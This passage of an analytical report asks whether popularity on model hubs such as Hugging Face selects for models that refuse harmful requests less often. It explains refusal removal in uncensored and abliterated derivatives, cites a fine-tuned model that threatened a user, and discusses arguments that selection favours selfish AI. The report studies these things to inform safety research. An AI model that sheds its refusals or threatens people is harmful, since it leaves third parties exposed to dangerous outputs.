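# Do open model hubs favor AI models that refuse less?

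## What are open model hubs, and what does it mean for a model to refuse less?

An open model hub is a website where people publish AI models for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face, which listed 2,977,069 models in June 2026. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site had 13 million users in 2025 and that more of them now make new models from existing ones instead of only downloading finished ones.

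An open model hub lets people download the model itself, whereas customers of a commercial chatbot only exchange text with a model that runs on the company's computers. A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts in training. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Huo Jingnan of NPR compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that after releasing such a model, the developer can no longer monitor how people use it and cannot reliably recall the copies already in circulation.

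### How a model comes to notice

Every model on Hugging Face has its own page, built from a file called a model card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the file contains text for human readers, preceded by a block of metadata where the uploader can declare the license, languages, training data and any parent model. The site turns this metadata into tags and search filters. Not every uploader provides a card; in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found one for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined.

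The site also displays download and like counts. A download is a request to the site's servers for certain files, which does not necessarily mean that a person used the model. Likes measure attention, which Hugging Face says does not always reflect use.

Visitors can sort the list by downloads, likes, date or "trending", and Hugging Face's *Full-text search* covers the text of every model card, so people can find a model by a single word in its card. According to Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, visits and likes move a model up the trending list, which makes it more visible. A model that gets lucky in its first days could therefore pull ahead of an equally good rival. Test scores can also help people find a model, because anyone can attach benchmark results to it, and the site shows them on the model's page and on a leaderboard for that benchmark. But according to the same checklist,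 most users discover models through social media, chat channels or newsletters, so the site's own lists account for only some of the attention a model gets.

The standard metadata has no field for how often a model refuses. A publisher who wants to advertise that a model refuses less has to say so in the model's name, a custom tag or the text of the card, and many do. Some people search for those words. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes an account, Triangle104, that chose which models to repackage by searching for such keywords. (Its profile and models are no longer on the site.) Because the site does not rank models by refusal, any connection between popularity and refusal has to come from what people search for, hear about or notice once they use a model.

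### How one model becomes another

A derivative is a model made from another model. Hugging Face distinguishes four relations between a derivative and its parent. To illustrate these, suppose a company publishes a chat model called Heron, with 8 billion parameters.

A hobbyist wants Heron to write better fiction, so she fine-tunes it by continuing its training on a few thousand short stories. Each batch changes the parameters slightly. She uploads the result as Heron-Story. A second user likes Heron-Story but wants detective stories, so he trains an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that works alongside the original ones without changing them. He publishes it as Heron-Noir.

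A third user folds the adapter into the model and merges the result with another descendant of Heron that writes good dialogue. A merge involves no further training. In its simplest form it is a weighted average, taken parameter by parameter:

new value = a × (value in the first parent) + (1 − a) × (value in the second parent)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. She calls the product Heron-Mix. It needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, since each of its 8 billion parameters takes up 16 bits. A fourth user quantizes it: he rounds every parameter so that it fits into 4 bits, which brings the total down to about 4 gigabytes, and uploads Heron-Mix-Small for people with ordinary laptops.

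Someone who downloads Heron-Mix-Small gets whatever refusal behavior remains after four parties have worked on the model. Its page will name Heron-Mix as the parent if the uploader filled in that field, and a curious user would have to trace the chain back from there. The company may well have tested Heron for safety before release, but nobody had to test the models derived from it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, criticizes open release in general for lacking any mechanism to evaluate derivatives before people use them.

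Real lineages look much like this, but with more branches. Laufer and colleagues trace the family of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, through 147 models and five generations. The original had eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Across the site, too, quantized copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to become parents, and merges are considerably rarer than the other kinds. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a record of about 3 million declared links between parents and children.

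However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that only 7% of downloads went to models two or more derivations away from an original. If refusal weakens only in such distant derivatives, comparatively few downloads are affected.

### How refusal gets into a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model, usually called a pretrained or base model, continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers teach it to refuse in later training. *SafeEvo* (2026), which traces how a model's internal refusal mechanisms change during this later training, uses the two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with the answers it should give, some of which are refusals. In preference optimization, the developer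 supplies two answers to the same request and marks one as better, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other.

Developers want a model to answer harmless requests and decline harmful ones. "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" is harmless despite the word "kill", while a request for instructions for building a bomb is harmful. A model's refusal rate is the share of a stated set of requests that it declines, so interpreting the rate requires knowing what kind of requests the set contains. A 95% refusal rate is good if the requests are for bomb-making instructions, but bad if they are about frozen programs. Training doesn't fully achieve either aim. Huo reports for NPR that some harmful requests get through, while users complain that chatbots refuse innocuous ones.

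Anyone who has a model's weights can make it refuse less, either by training it on additional examples or by editing its parameters directly. The change is saved in the model file and carries over to every copy, whereas a prompt worded to get around refusals affects only the conversation it is used in.

### Four things that people call "uncensored"

The word "uncensored" appears in the names of thousands of models, and people use it for at least four situations that have different causes.

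Some makers remove refusal on purpose. 10a Labs reserves the word for this case, and the result is a refusal-removed model. The removal is often incomplete. *Code Red!* (2025), which tested how language models respond to harmful programming requests, included several fine-tunes whose makers had deleted refusals from the training data. These models were generally more harmful than their parent models but often still issued warnings or offered a harmless alternative, perhaps because some of the parent's safety training had survived.

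A model can also come to refuse less without anyone intending it. The hobbyist who trained Heron on short stories may have weakened the effects of the company's safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, concludes that further training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically degrade safety.

A base model straight from pretraining will often comply with a harmful request because no one has trained it to refuse. Such never-aligned models are easily counted together with models whose refusals were removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, including Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pretrained base model from the French company Mistral. 10a Labs, using a narrower definition and data that run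 a year later, found 3,471 originals. The two teams also searched differently, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who quotes a number of "uncensored models" should say whether it includes never-aligned ones.

In the last and mildest situation, the maker only wants the model to stop turning down harmless requests. Suppose a model declines 10% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, and a derivative declines 2% of the harmless ones and still 90% of the harmful ones. The derivative refuses less than its parent, but hardly anyone would call it less safe. In practice, harmless and harmful requests are hard to separate, because many requests are harmful from one person and useful from another. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in catching criminals and in cybersecurity research.

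These distinctions matter for interpreting popularity. Users may choose a model that refuses less because another model wouldn't discuss frozen programs, or because they want bomb recipes, and we can't distinguish these motives from download counts alone.

### Why refusal is only one part of safety

A model that refuses often can still behave dangerously when it does answer, and a test that only counts refusals would miss this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. The model refused more often than the open models in the same study. But when it did answer, one version threatened to kill the user for voting in an election, which the original model had not done.

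A failure to answer is also not always a refusal. In the audit in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a small model called VibeThinker-3B scored 18.3% and 14.5% on two measurements of unsafe answering, while two other small reasoning models scored above 53%. These scores made it look much safer, but it had produced a recorded answer in only 63.8% and 82.1% of cases, compared with at least 94% for every other model, and a missing answer may just be a malfunction. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) uses one automated judge for whether a fine-tuned model's response is harmful and another for whether the model complied, and finds that incoherent responses make the safety verdicts unreliable.

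Other safeguards do not depend on the model refusing. A company can use a filter to block dangerous questions or answers, and it can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that even a compliant model can provide little of it. Casper and colleagues judge that removing whole areas of science from the data can give fairly durable protection, though one attempt at filtering proved ineffective. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave off the filters around it, but the model's training to refuse is part of the download. Open-weight models therefore rely more on refusal than commercial chatbots do, even though refusal is fairly easy to remove.

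Removing a model's refusals may also change its other behavior. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared models with and without their refusals on 21,600 up-or-down predictions about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. The edited models' predictions shifted even though no model refuses this task. A model edited this way therefore differs from its parent in other ways too, and users may adopt or abandon it for reasons unrelated to refusal.

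### The dispute

People disagree about whether popularity causes models on hubs to refuse less. Those who think it does argue from natural selection. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, describes models that people download and fine-tune as varying in fitness, and so in how widely others adopt them, and a 2023 essay in TIME warned that such selection effects make AI systems hard to control. On hubs, the argument goes, users dislike refusals, so they download, recommend and build on models that refuse less, and the share of models that refuse shrinks with each round of copying. The other side can accept that refusal is declining but attribute the decline to chance, or to training for other purposes that removes refusals as a by-product. *MAIAM*, for instance, predicts that the gap between the model that was tested and the models in use will widen with every generation, and its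 argument doesn't depend on users' tastes. Either side could cite Laufer and colleagues, who found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which means that derivatives tend to change in a common direction. Shared tools and habits among developers could produce that pattern. Laufer and colleagues suspect market pressure and developers' preferences, but they tracked traits such as licenses and languages and did not measure refusal.

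## What would count as selection against refusal, as opposed to chance or deliberate change?

Selection against refusal would mean that people copy some models more than others because those models refuse fewer harmful requests. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes. As the philosophers Boudry and Friederich restate them in *The Selfish Machine*, individuals differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness, or here, differential copying), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

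On a hub, variation means models differ in how often they refuse the same set of harmful requests. Inheritance means a derivative's refusal rate is closer to its parent's than to that of a model picked at random. The resemblance can be loose. If Heron refuses 90% of the requests, its fine-tunes refuse between 60% and 90%, and the average model on the hub refuses 40%, then the fine-tunes have inherited much of Heron's refusal. Differential copying means people copy low-refusal models at a different rate than high-refusal ones.

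"Copying" can mean downloading a model, which puts another copy of the same file on someone's computer, or making a derivative, which adds a new model to the hub. Thousands of people might chat with a model that nobody builds on. Anyone claiming selection therefore has to specify whether they mean selection among the models people run or the models people publish.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them doesn't show that refusal itself affects how many descendants a model leaves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives stricter conditions in an appendix, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Individuals with the trait must leave more (or fewer) descendants partly because of it. Their offspring must also retain the trait without "developmental bias", meaning that they don't tend to differ from their parents in one particular direction.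 It is unclear whether models on hubs meet either requirement.

### Separating copying from modification

The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, splits the change in a population's average into a part due to copying and a part due to modification:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

For refusal on a hub, the symbols mean the following:

- z is a parent model's refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. The change in mean z is the average among the derivatives minus the average among the parents.
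- w is the number of derivatives a parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents.
- Δz is the average refusal rate of a parent's derivatives minus the parent's own rate.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average, over all parents, of (w − w̄) × (z − mean z). It is negative when models that refuse less leave more derivatives.
- E means the average over all parents. In E(wΔz), each parent's Δz is multiplied by w, so parents with many derivatives count for more.

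If each parent has w derivatives with an average refusal rate of z + Δz, the new population's mean is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old mean and substituting Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄ × (mean z) gives the equation. It holds for any population in which every new member has a parent in the old one, whatever caused the change. Cov(w, z)/w̄ can be called the copying term and E(wΔz)/w̄ the modification term.

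Take 100 parent models. Ninety refuse 80% of the harmful requests in a test and ten refuse 20%, so the mean is 74%.

Suppose people make only exact copies, two of each high-refusal model and four of each low-refusal model. The next generation has 180 models at 80% and 40 at 20%, so its mean is 15,200/220, or 69.1%. The covariance is −10.8 and w̄ is 2.2, so the copying term is −10.8/2.2, or −4.9 percentage points. The modification term is zero because every copy is identical to its parent.

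Suppose every parent has two derivatives, and each derivative's refusal rate is 5 points lower than its parent's, perhaps because its maker trained it on short stories. The mean refusal rate falls to 69%. The covariance is zero because all parents have the same number of derivatives, and the modification term is (2 × −5)/2, or −5 points. This is biased modification, and it lowers refusal even though no model is more popular than any other.

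If people instead make exact copies but choose the parents at random, the expected change is zero, but the mean can still change considerably by chance, especially when there are few copies. This is called neutral drift. With 20 copies, each of a parent picked at random from the 100, the mean falls by 6 points or more about 13% of the time. With 200 copies, a fall of even 5 points happens less than once in a thousand tries.

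A fall in the average from 74% to about 69% isn't enough to tell these cases apart. The average can fall even when models that refuse more are copied more. If the high-refusal parents have four derivatives each, the low-refusal parents have two, and every derivative's refusal rate is 5 points lower than its parent's, the average falls to 71.8%. To distinguish the causes, researchers need to count each parent's derivatives and test parents and derivatives on the same requests.

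Real hubs also receive models that have no parent there. If companies added ten never-aligned models that refused nothing to the original 100, the mean would drop from 74% to 67.3% without any copying. A study of selection has to exclude these models or count them separately.

Deliberate removal of refusals counts as biased modification in the equation, but demand can still motivate it. Someone might strip the refusals from Heron because he expects the result to attract more downloads. The drop in refusals from Heron to his version appears in the modification term. If other people then build on his version more than on Heron, that difference appears in the copying term. So a large modification term doesn't rule out an influence of popularity on refusal. To assess that influence, we would also have to know why people modify models.

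### How luck makes some models popular

One AI model can have vastly more downloads than another without having any quality the other lacks. In neutral models of culture, such gaps can arise even though people copy what others have chosen without regard to its merits. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan applied such a model to first names in 2004.

Imagine 100 equally good AI models with one download each. Every new visitor picks one past download at random and downloads the same model. The first model to gain a download is then twice as likely as any other to be picked next. After a very large number of visitors, the most popular model has on average about 5.2% of all downloads and the least popular about 0.01%. The top ten together have about a third. If we ran the process again, different models would probably be the most popular.

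Visitors to Hugging Face can copy each other in this way by following its download counts and trending list. The existence of a few very popular models is therefore poor evidence that users selected them for any particular trait. This doesn't show that popularity there is mostly luck, since some models are better than others and people notice.

Hits also make neutral drift stronger. Suppose one of the 100 parents, picked by luck, receives half of all copies while the others share the rest equally. There is a 90% chance that the lucky model is a high-refusal one, which raises the mean to about 77%, and a 10% chance that it is a low-refusal one, which lowers the mean to about 47%. The expected change is still zero, but anyone who saw the 27-point fall would look for a reason other than luck.

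This makes the number of models a misleading measure of the amount of evidence. Ten thousand derivatives of one low-refusal model that became popular by chance provide little more evidence about users' preferences than the original does, because they all inherited its refusal rate. A convincing test would compare many model families that became popular independently.

### Hitchhiking

Even if such a test found that low-refusal models reliably get more copies, their low refusal might not be the reason. A trait can spread because it is inherited along with another trait that people select, which biologists call hitchhiking. This happens easily on a hub because anyone who copies a model copies all its traits.

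Heron's developer could have trained it only lightly to refuse and also made it run unusually well on laptops. If people download and build on Heron because it runs well on their laptops, low refusal spreads with it and the copying term is negative, just as it would be if users wanted a model that refuses less. The Price equation can't distinguish the two cases because a covariance doesn't show what caused it.

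For someone worried about harmful requests, the immediate result is the same whether users chose Heron for its laptop performance or because it rarely refused. But the remedy differs, because a rival that ran equally well and refused more could attract only the users who came for the laptop performance.

The obvious test for selection against refusal is to compare models that differ in refusal and little else. A refusal-removed model and its parent nearly meet this condition, but Fafuła found that such edits also shifted the models' stock market predictions. Merges complicate the comparison further because they can inherit their refusal behavior from one parent and the abilities that make them popular from another.

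### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks makes the best-known argument for expecting selection to make AI worse. He writes mainly about future AI agents that act with little supervision, and his argument has five steps.

1. Natural selection operates wherever there is variation, inheritance and differential copying. Hendrycks applies it to ideas, languages and web browsers as well as to animals.
2. AI systems meet these conditions. Many different ones exist, developers base new ones on old ones, and some spread more than others. Even a system that a developer trains from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse successful designs and data.
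3. Competition makes the selection strong. Developers who spend effort on safety risk losing ground to those who don't. As a historical example, Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that followed explicit rules people could inspect, with later systems that learn for themselves and that even their makers don't fully understand.
4. Selection tends to favor selfish behavior, by which he means behavior that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better.
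5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish. Some developers may build safe ones, but less scrupulous systems will outcompete them.

The point about options in step 4 is the easiest to apply to refusal. A model that declines some requests can do fewer things for its users, so a model that accepts them has an advantage with anyone who makes such requests. The size of that advantage depends on how many people make them and how much they mind being refused. Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute on a hub, where publishers often declare each model's parent. Most of the disagreement is about steps 3 and 4.

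Boudry and Friederich object that people choose which AI systems to copy, so a better comparison is the breeding of domestic animals. Dog breeders have produced many meek and obedient breeds by preventing aggressive dogs from having puppies. This fully satisfies Lewontin's conditions, yet the outcome is the opposite of selfishness. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so whether domestication produces safe animals depends on what the breeders want.

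Hendrycks anticipates this objection and replies that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so artificial selection is hard to distinguish from natural selection in practice. That seems plausible for a company whose rivals are about to release a faster model, but much less so for a hobbyist who downloads a model to help with her novel, since she won't fall behind a competitor if she picks one that refuses more. On hubs, then, what the people choosing models want matters a great deal, and we can't deduce the direction of selection just from the fact that models compete.

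Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has made some technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records because passengers want safe flights, and regulators enforce standards. But passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, whereas most of the harm from a model that explains how to build a bomb falls on people who had no part in choosing it. The aviation example is therefore less reassuring about refusal than about harms to a model's own users, such as bad medical advice.

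*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A hub has features of both. Somebody decides to make each copy, as a breeder would, but nobody decides what the whole population should look like. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

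Boudry answered that human control makes the danger less imminent than claimed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can only judge a complex system by its behavior, and tests of behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. Something similar could happen to refusal on a hub. The novelist judges a model by its prose and probably never asks it for bomb instructions, so she wouldn't notice whether it still refuses them. In that case she isn't deliberately selecting for or against refusal, and it can drift, erode through modification or hitchhike.

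### Deliberate modification, and a claim that cannot fail

Another objection is that differences between models don't arise the way mutations do. In textbook cases of natural selection, mutations are mostly small and undirected, but engineers can make large changes, have some idea of what those changes will do, and borrow freely across lineages. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection explains less as lineages mix in this way.

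Hubs fit this description well. A person can remove the refusals from a model in one step, and the same training data or adapter recipe can change dozens of unrelated models in the same way. If most of the decline in refusal came from such changes, crediting selection would be misleading. But selection can still act on deliberate changes, just as breeders who knew exactly which puppies they would get could still sell more of some than of others. Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold when intelligent people supply the variation, and they consider who does the selecting more important than who supplies the variants.

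Laufer and colleagues found that sibling fine-tunes on Hugging Face resemble each other more than they resemble their parent, which suggests that modification there has a direction, at least for the traits they tracked. This conflicts with the stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which requires inheritance without developmental bias. However, Hendrycks presents those conditions as sufficient for evolution by natural selection and doesn't claim that they are necessary. A population with biased modification can still be under selection, and we need the Price equation or something like it to estimate how much selection and biased modification each contribute.

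Another danger is defining the terms so that the claim can't be false. Hendrycks uses "fitness" for the degree to which an AI system spreads, which makes "the fittest models spread most" true whichever models spread. He also defines selfishness very broadly. His definition covers an AI so charming that people become attached to it, and one that leaves workers jobless by automating their tasks, even if it has no concept of a worker.

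Boudry and Friederich describe a related problem in Hendrycks's argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition of selection, which includes dog breeding, to establish that selection will occur, but his prediction of selfishness depends on the blind selection that prevails in the wild. Because the minimal definition applies equally to wolves and spaniels, it doesn't support that prediction. Saying that a spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears adds nothing to the observation that people like floppy ears.

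The claim about hubs can avoid this problem if its supporters measure refusal separately from popularity and say beforehand what would refute the claim. For instance, they could predict that among models of similar size, age and ability, those that refuse fewer harmful requests will have more derivatives. The claim would be wrong for that hub and period if researchers then found no difference across many independent families, or that models that refuse more have more derivatives.

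### Model lineages as the things that evolve

Dalla Riva (2026) gives a more formal account in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The paper examines which distinctions between states of the world a language model must track to do its tasks, and how competition between models affects this. The evolving individuals in this account are whole trained models and their lineages. Training a single model counts as development, like the growth of an embryo, while fine-tuning and distillation count as reproduction. Changes to the data, the design or the later training count as mutation, and benchmark performance counts as fitness.

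Dalla Riva then lists assumptions under which standard mathematical results about evolving populations apply to model lineages. Each lineage's way of representing the world must stay fixed while people evaluate it. Its fitness must depend only on how well that representation serves the tasks, not on which other models are around. The chance that a model becomes a parent must be proportional to its fitness, and its offspring must inherit its representation apart from random mutations that depend only on the current parent. These assumptions yield a Wright–Fisher process, a standard model in which each member of a new generation has a randomly chosen parent, and fitter parents are more likely to be chosen. If all parents are equally fit, the same process produces neutral drift.

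Dalla Riva tested the theory on populations of tiny language models trained on translations of three books. Selection weakly but persistently reduced the average error over the generations. The results deviated from the expected effect of selection by about as much as random sampling would cause.

Hendrycks and Dalla Riva start from nearly the same conditions, but Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfishness, whereas Dalla Riva expects it to make models better at whatever distinctions the evaluations reward. Dalla Riva's approach seems more useful for studying refusal because it focuses on what people evaluate. If a benchmark contains no harmful requests, a model's willingness to answer them can't raise its score directly. It could still affect the score indirectly, for example if models that refuse harmful requests also refuse some of the benchmark's harmless questions.

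Dalla Riva doesn't claim that today's model ecosystem satisfies the assumptions, and considers them more realistic for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. Some departures from them, such as borrowing a good design from another lineage, only speed up the process. Others change its outcome, such as rapid changes in the tasks people care about, fitness that depends strongly on what other models exist, and engineers who change the objective itself. Hubs probably exhibit all three, since new uses for models appear every few months, trending lists make a model's success depend on its competitors, and someone who strips out refusals has changed the objective. The account is therefore useful for deciding what to measure, but it can't be used to predict what will happen to refusal on Hugging Face.

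### An experiment with selection and a neutral control

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled the rules of selection. They set up populations of 20 AI agents that earned money by doing arithmetic for 25 rounds. In each round, all the agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

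All the agents used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. The researchers first had Claude write 20 variations on a short prompt that introduced the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic service. Whenever an agent left the population, Claude created a replacement by rewriting another agent's prompt. Claude was told to vary the prompt, but not what would make it successful. The agents had no memory, feedback or information about how they earned money, so they couldn't plan to exploit the rules.

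The experiment had two markets. Agents in both started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they produced (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Agents with a negative balance went bankrupt and left. To replace each one, the researchers picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round. Selection was harsh, because at the initial levels of accuracy and token use, the average agent in either market lost a little over 200 units a round.

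A neutral condition had no money at all. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. This kept variation and inheritance but took away any systematic difference in copying, so that a consistent change in behavior could only come from the rewriting. They ran each condition ten times, using the same arithmetic problems across conditions, and obtained the following averages:

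| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The same starting population changed in opposite directions in the two markets. In the accuracy market, prompts came to recommend working step by step and checking the result. In the token market, they came to tell the agent to show no reasoning, and one described it as a "silent calculator". Agents in the token market ended up answering correctly only a tenth of the time, although wrong answers were rewarded no more than right ones.

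Accuracy collapsed because it was tied to token use. Across the 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were right more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection hadn't created it. Claude does better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps, so when the token market favored short answers, it also favored agents that skipped steps. Pilgrim and colleagues call these correlated traits. The effect resembles hitchhiking, except that the two traits shared a mechanism rather than just happening to occur in the same lineage.

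In the neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, apparently because Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117) and could have been chance, but the researchers couldn't rule out biased modification. Without this control, one would have credited selection with the whole 57-point rise in the accuracy market. When results were compared with the neutral condition, selection could explain the higher accuracy in that market (p = 0.041) and both declines in the token market, but not the increase in token use in the accuracy market, which didn't differ significantly from the neutral result. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation increased over ten generations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, had no such control, so it couldn't rule out this kind of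 bias.

In the neutral condition, random copying alone also made some lineages spread and others die out. Each of the 20 founders started with 5% of the population, and by the end about 13 of their lineages had typically died out while the largest had grown to 32%. Selection in the token market had a much stronger effect. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

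The experiment shows that selection can change the behavior of AI systems even when nobody intends the change, and that it can worsen a trait that has no price. It doesn't show that this happens to refusal on hubs. Pilgrim and colleagues did not measure refusal, and their agents inherited a short text, whereas derivatives on a hub inherit billions of parameters. They also imposed a severe selection rule. On a hub, unpopular models don't go bankrupt, and people can still download them years later. Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of task, and they describe the setup as deliberately unrealistic.

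Refusal could follow the same path as accuracy only if it were correlated with something users reward. Suppose the models that most readily followed unusual instructions in fiction also most readily followed harmful ones. Writers who kept choosing these models would then lower the refusal rate for harmful requests without making any such requests themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues could check for such a correlation directly because they recorded both traits in every agent. On a hub, someone would have to test many models for refusal and for the qualities users might want instead, then see which of these predicts copying when the others are held constant.

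## Are models that refuse less downloaded more?

People have downloaded models labeled "uncensored" from Hugging Face tens of millions of times. This total doesn't establish that users prefer models that refuse less, since some individual ordinary models have been downloaded about as often. To establish that, we would need to know how often people would have downloaded the same models if the models had still refused, which no published study appears to have measured. The existing counts do show roughly how large this part of the hub is, provided we're careful about what they include.

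### What counts as a download

Hugging Face counts each request for certain files as a download. According to its *Models Download Stats*, the file is usually a small configuration file, and a request for information about the file counts even if the file itself isn't fetched. A program that checks its copy of a model every morning could therefore add 30 downloads a month without downloading anything. The figures also include repeat downloads by the same user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, so a hundred downloads could all come from one person.

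The download count also depends on the file format. GGUF is a popular format for running models on home computers, and a GGUF page often offers the same model at several levels of compression. Hugging Face counts each GGUF file separately, so someone who downloads all ten files on a page adds ten downloads, though Hugging Face thinks most people take only one.

Many downloads are automated. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, warns that bots, repeated requests and automated tests inflate download counts, especially for small models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone actually uses.

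Download counts also miss some use. A company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers. People can also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese site ModelScope or Ollama, a registry and program for running models at home. 10a Labs, an AI security company, examined 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It found that 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

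Hugging Face's download count also leaves out people who use hosted models without downloading them, and this gap is probably growing. In October 2025, only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many hosted models, was uncensored. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that more recently began offering refusal-removed models through a web page and a programming interface.

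Hugging Face's all-time download count for a model can even go down. Publishers posted examples in a thread on the site's forum, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. One person pointed out in reply that outsiders can't tell whether such a drop is a bug or a correction.

Download counts are still somewhat useful. *The ATOM Report* finds that they correlate strongly with the other available data on the use of open models. They can show that one large family of models is much more popular than another, but a 20% difference between two models could easily come from a few programs that download one of them many times.

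### 43 million downloads of "uncensored" models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the most detailed count. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or model cards contained words such as "uncensored", "abliterated", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak". Removing image generators and other models that don't produce text left 8,608 repositories (the sets of files behind models' pages) from 1,303 accounts. They had 43.1 million downloads by September 9, 2025, but 837 had no download count, so the true total is somewhat higher. Those with a count averaged about 5,500 downloads each.

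At that time, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular model that still had its refusals, had 38.4 million downloads alone. All the uncensored models together had only about 12% more. This comparison gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show what users prefer, because the Qwen model had a well-known company behind it and we don't know how many of its downloads came from automated software.

The 43.1 million downloads are for models whose descriptions matched a broad list of keywords, and some of those models may not refuse less. The list included "roleplay", but a model made for role-play may refuse as much as its parent did. It also included "unsafe", which could match a card that only warns about unsafe outputs. A keyword search also misses models that refuse less but aren't described that way, such as Heron-Story, the fiction model whose maker weakened its refusals by accident.

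Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. The prompts were mostly plain requests for things like phishing scripts or election disinformation. Sokhansanj used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones.

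The difference is large enough to conclude, even from a small sample, that modified models usually refuse much less. But the two averages don't compare each modified model with the model it was made from. The unmodified average also depends heavily on one model, a version of Qwen-14B that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs. It complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. The modified models still failed to comply with a fifth of the prompts, mostly by refusing, since errors and nonsense made up only about 3% of their responses.

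Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by taking one per family, favoring large and recent ones, and requiring signs of deliberate modification. We can therefore infer little about the models that got into the larger dataset because their cards mentioned role-play. The sample also wasn't weighted by downloads, so we can't conclude that 80% compliance is typical of the models people downloaded.

### A few accounts supply most of the downloads

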